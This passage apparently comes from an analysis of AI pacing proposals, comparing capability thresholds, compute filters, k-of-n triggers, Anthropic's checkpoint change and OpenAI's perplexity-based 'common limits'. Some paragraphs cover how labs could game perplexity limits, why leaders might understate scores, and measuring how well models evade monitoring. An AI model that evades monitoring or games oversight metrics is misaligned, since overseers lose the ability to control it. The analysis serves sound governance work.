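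Any design also needs a rule for scores near the threshold. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99 on its capability index, with an interval from 151.54 to 158.38. A threshold of 155 would be above the central estimate but within the interval. If scores rise 14 points a year, a rule that used the top of the interval would fire almost four months earlier than one that used the central estimate, and a rule that used the bottom would fire about two months later. Using the top would reverse the burden of proof, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.

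### Relative thresholds and early filters

A threshold relative to the best or largest model limits the number of labs that need testing. For instance, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the state of the art. All six labs in the earlier comparison on Epoch's index reached a score of 150 within nine months of OpenAI, so they would all count under that definition.

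A model can still be dangerous after others overtake it. If a 2027 model could guide a novice through building a weapon, it could still do so in 2029, when it might be too far behind to count as frontier. A threshold set relative to the frontier is therefore sensible for choosing which labs to test first, but it is a poor way to decide when safeguards may end.

Koessler and colleagues would use training compute as an initial filter and capabilities as the main trigger for safeguards. This form of alert followed by action saves effort as long as the filter rarely misses a dangerous model. The later test can't catch models that the filter missed. If the filter catches 70% of dangerous models and the test catches 80% of those, together they catch only 56%.

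Compute may already be too weak a filter at the thresholds American states have chosen. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites Jared Kaplan's disclosure that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, many of them far fewer. A filter set at 10^26 would have let those models through untested, including some that advanced the frontier.

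Brundage and colleagues recommend combining periodic in-depth assessments with continuous automated monitoring and reviews after major events, such as a new release or a serious incident. Under their proposal, audit findings would lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stopped being true. Alerts could lapse in the same way, and an alert about a model that its developer has since withdrawn or retrained shouldn't keep counting towards a pause.

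### When waiting for a second lab defeats the purpose

A rule that waits for two labs makes sense when the harm depends on the total across labs, because the first lab's crossing then does only part of the damage. It defeats the purpose when one system is enough to cause the harm and the response is slow. Suppose safeguards take six months to prepare. Under an "any" rule, they are ready six months after the first crossing. Under a 2-of-10 rule, they are ready after about nine months on average, or after 21 months if one lab is as far ahead as in the earlier example. At the current pace, the time horizon of the best models roughly triples in six months.

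The wait could be even longer if crossing the threshold helps the leader. A lab whose AI speeds up its research may pull so far ahead that its models are far beyond the threshold by the time a second lab crosses it. Automated AI research is therefore one of the worst places for a k-of-n trigger, even though evidence of a crossing there is unusually hard to interpret. Confirmation has to come from a second kind of evidence about the same lab.

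One compromise is for every lab to start preparing safeguards at the first crossing but halt work only at the second. If preparation takes six months and the second crossing comes three months after the first, the safeguards will still be ready six months after the first. The 2-of-10 condition then delays only the halt, and a false alarm wastes preparation but doesn't stop anyone's work.

### Anthropic turns a trigger into a checkpoint

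Anthropic has made this kind of change to one of its thresholds. Its original 2023 policy required stronger safeguards once a model was capable of autonomous replication and adaptation. Painter describes the concern as an AI system that could spread across the internet and commit fraud to pay for its own operation. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the threshold with a "checkpoint". According to the changelog in its current policy, reaching the checkpoint no longer triggers higher safety standards automatically. Instead, the company evaluates the model further and speeds up its work on stronger safeguards.

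Anthropic explained that it had set the original threshold partly to have one in place while it learned more about the threats. It had since concluded that these abilities, at the levels it first considered, did not require the ASL-3 safeguards it later applied to Claude Opus 4. The threshold was based on the premise that a model above it was dangerous enough to need the response, and that premise had failed. Better testing could not have fixed this, because even a perfectly measured crossing would have triggered safeguards that Anthropic thought unnecessary.

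The same update added a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development. Painter made a similar shift, from worrying about replication to seeing automated research as the more important turning point. The replication test remained as an early warning, while other thresholds triggered automatic safeguards.

This was a reasonable use of the cost-of-error rule, because more evaluation is a small burden and can start on weak evidence. But a checkpoint commits a company to much less than a trigger does. Further evaluation can go on indefinitely, as Anthropic's inconclusive laboratory study of biological risk showed. A checkpoint would be stronger with a deadline and a default, neither of which Anthropic's summary of the change mentions. For example, the stricter safeguards could apply if the evaluation is still inconclusive after three months.

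In the same update, Anthropic lengthened the interval between required comprehensive assessments from three to six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model. An assessment would be due sooner if effective compute (a measure that includes efficiency gains) had grown fourfold. The company had found that the shorter interval made its teams favour frequent testing over thorough testing. Fewer assessments also mean fewer chances of wrongly finding that a threshold has been crossed, but a real crossing can go unnoticed for up to three months longer.

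Anthropic suggests in its current policy that the two-stage approach could be extended to automated research. The company writes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger lighter versions of the same precautions. With such a threshold, the doubts about Anthropic's July models could have led to some of the precautions months before the company announced a crossing in November.

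### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

OpenAI's recent proposal instead uses one main measure for every lab. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. When a model reads a text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens that actually come next. A lower value means better prediction. At a log-perplexity of 0.7, the model gives the correct token a typical probability of about 50%.

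Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. Under the proposal, developers would promise not to cross "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

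On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's call for limits on superintelligence, though they consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Constantin reports that they call perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ" and would tie the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. They don't say where that threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that crossed it.

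*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a scheme in which each lab would adopt the common limits for itself. The first lab to reach a limit would stop there while the others continued until they reached it too. With ten similar labs, the second would arrive about three months later. This avoids halting labs that are still far from the limit, but the leader bears almost all the harm of a false crossing. The leader therefore has the strongest motive to understate its score.

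### What one yardstick gains

A single measure needs fewer tests. In the earlier example, 120 tests a year gave a 70% chance of at least one false crossing. Measuring each of the 30 models once, with the same 1% error rate, would reduce that chance to 26%. Labs can also measure loss as soon as pretraining ends. Kaplan notes that labs can use loss at that stage to forecast how strong a model will be, so a limit could take effect before a lab finishes a dangerous model.

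Small errors in the measure matter less when progress is rapid. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examined OpenAI's scores for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. An error of 0.01 would have shifted the date of crossing a threshold by five and a half months at the old rate, but shifts it by about 23 days at the new one.

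At the same speed of 0.156 a year, OpenAI's models would pass from 0.70 to 0.68 in less than seven weeks. Developers who waited until their models entered that range to start work on new monitoring methods would almost certainly be late.

The acceleration is somewhat uncertain. OpenAI measured all 13 models on one fixed set of text from its own code, which the models had not seen in training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI admits the set is small. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but considers possible.

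Scores from different labs also need adjusting before they can be compared. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 700 on the same text, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300. The first scores 0.70 per token and the second 0.54, so a limit that stops any model scoring below 0.68 would stop only the second. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove the difference, and several OpenAI employees replied that such an adjustment was not hard.

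### What one yardstick leaves out

Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss figures and three objections. The most serious objection is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems, write code and act as assistants. 凤凰网科技 reports Kaplan's comparisons, which use Anthropic's internal capability score.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
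|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Nearly the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Nearly the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, though o3 scored 12 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, though their scores differed by 22 points. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If labs had set a limit just beyond GPT-4's score in 2023, GPT-5.2 might not have reached it, although the models had improved greatly by then.

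Kaplan's second objection is that perplexity is easy to game. A lab could easily avoid a limit by adjusting its training so that the loss got worse while the model remained just as capable. Zach Stein-Perlman made the same criticism in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberately sabotaging the score would be trivial, but thought most other plausible measures were even easier to manipulate. That is a fair defence of using perplexity to track progress, but a weaker defence of using it to set a limit, because labs have much more reason to manipulate a number that can be used to stop their work.

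Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk that models acquire unintended aims. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit could reduce one danger and increase another that the yardstick doesn't measure. Labs could also use the wait to find better training methods, as Lorica notes, so capabilities might jump once labs moved past the limit.

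Kaplan would therefore track three more things alongside loss: how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. If crossing any of the four thresholds stopped a lab, 30 models would again mean 120 tests a year and a 70% chance of a false halt. But if a positive result only raised an alert, and a halt required an independent retest with the same 1% error rate, the yearly chance of a false halt would fall to about 1% while all four measures stayed in use.

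Some proposals avoid capability thresholds altogether. Stein-Perlman prefers a cap on compute. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would restrict the compute that companies use to improve capabilities, which requires someone to classify their projects. They accept more false positives to avoid false negatives, because a safety project wrongly counted as capabilities work loses some compute, whereas wrongly exempting a capabilities project opens a loophole that others can use. Counting all of a company's work would close every loophole but would leave no extra compute for safety research, so they exempt some categories.

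Someone outside the labs needs to check each of these measures. OpenAI takes its test text from its own code, which it is unlikely to give to rivals, and a model trained on that text would score too well. A limit common to all labs would need a shared test text that no developer had seen, probably held by an auditor. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give outside evaluators about as much access as the company's own risk assessors have. They would monitor how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. Evaluators with that access could also measure a model's loss themselves and look for signs that a lab had raised it on purpose.
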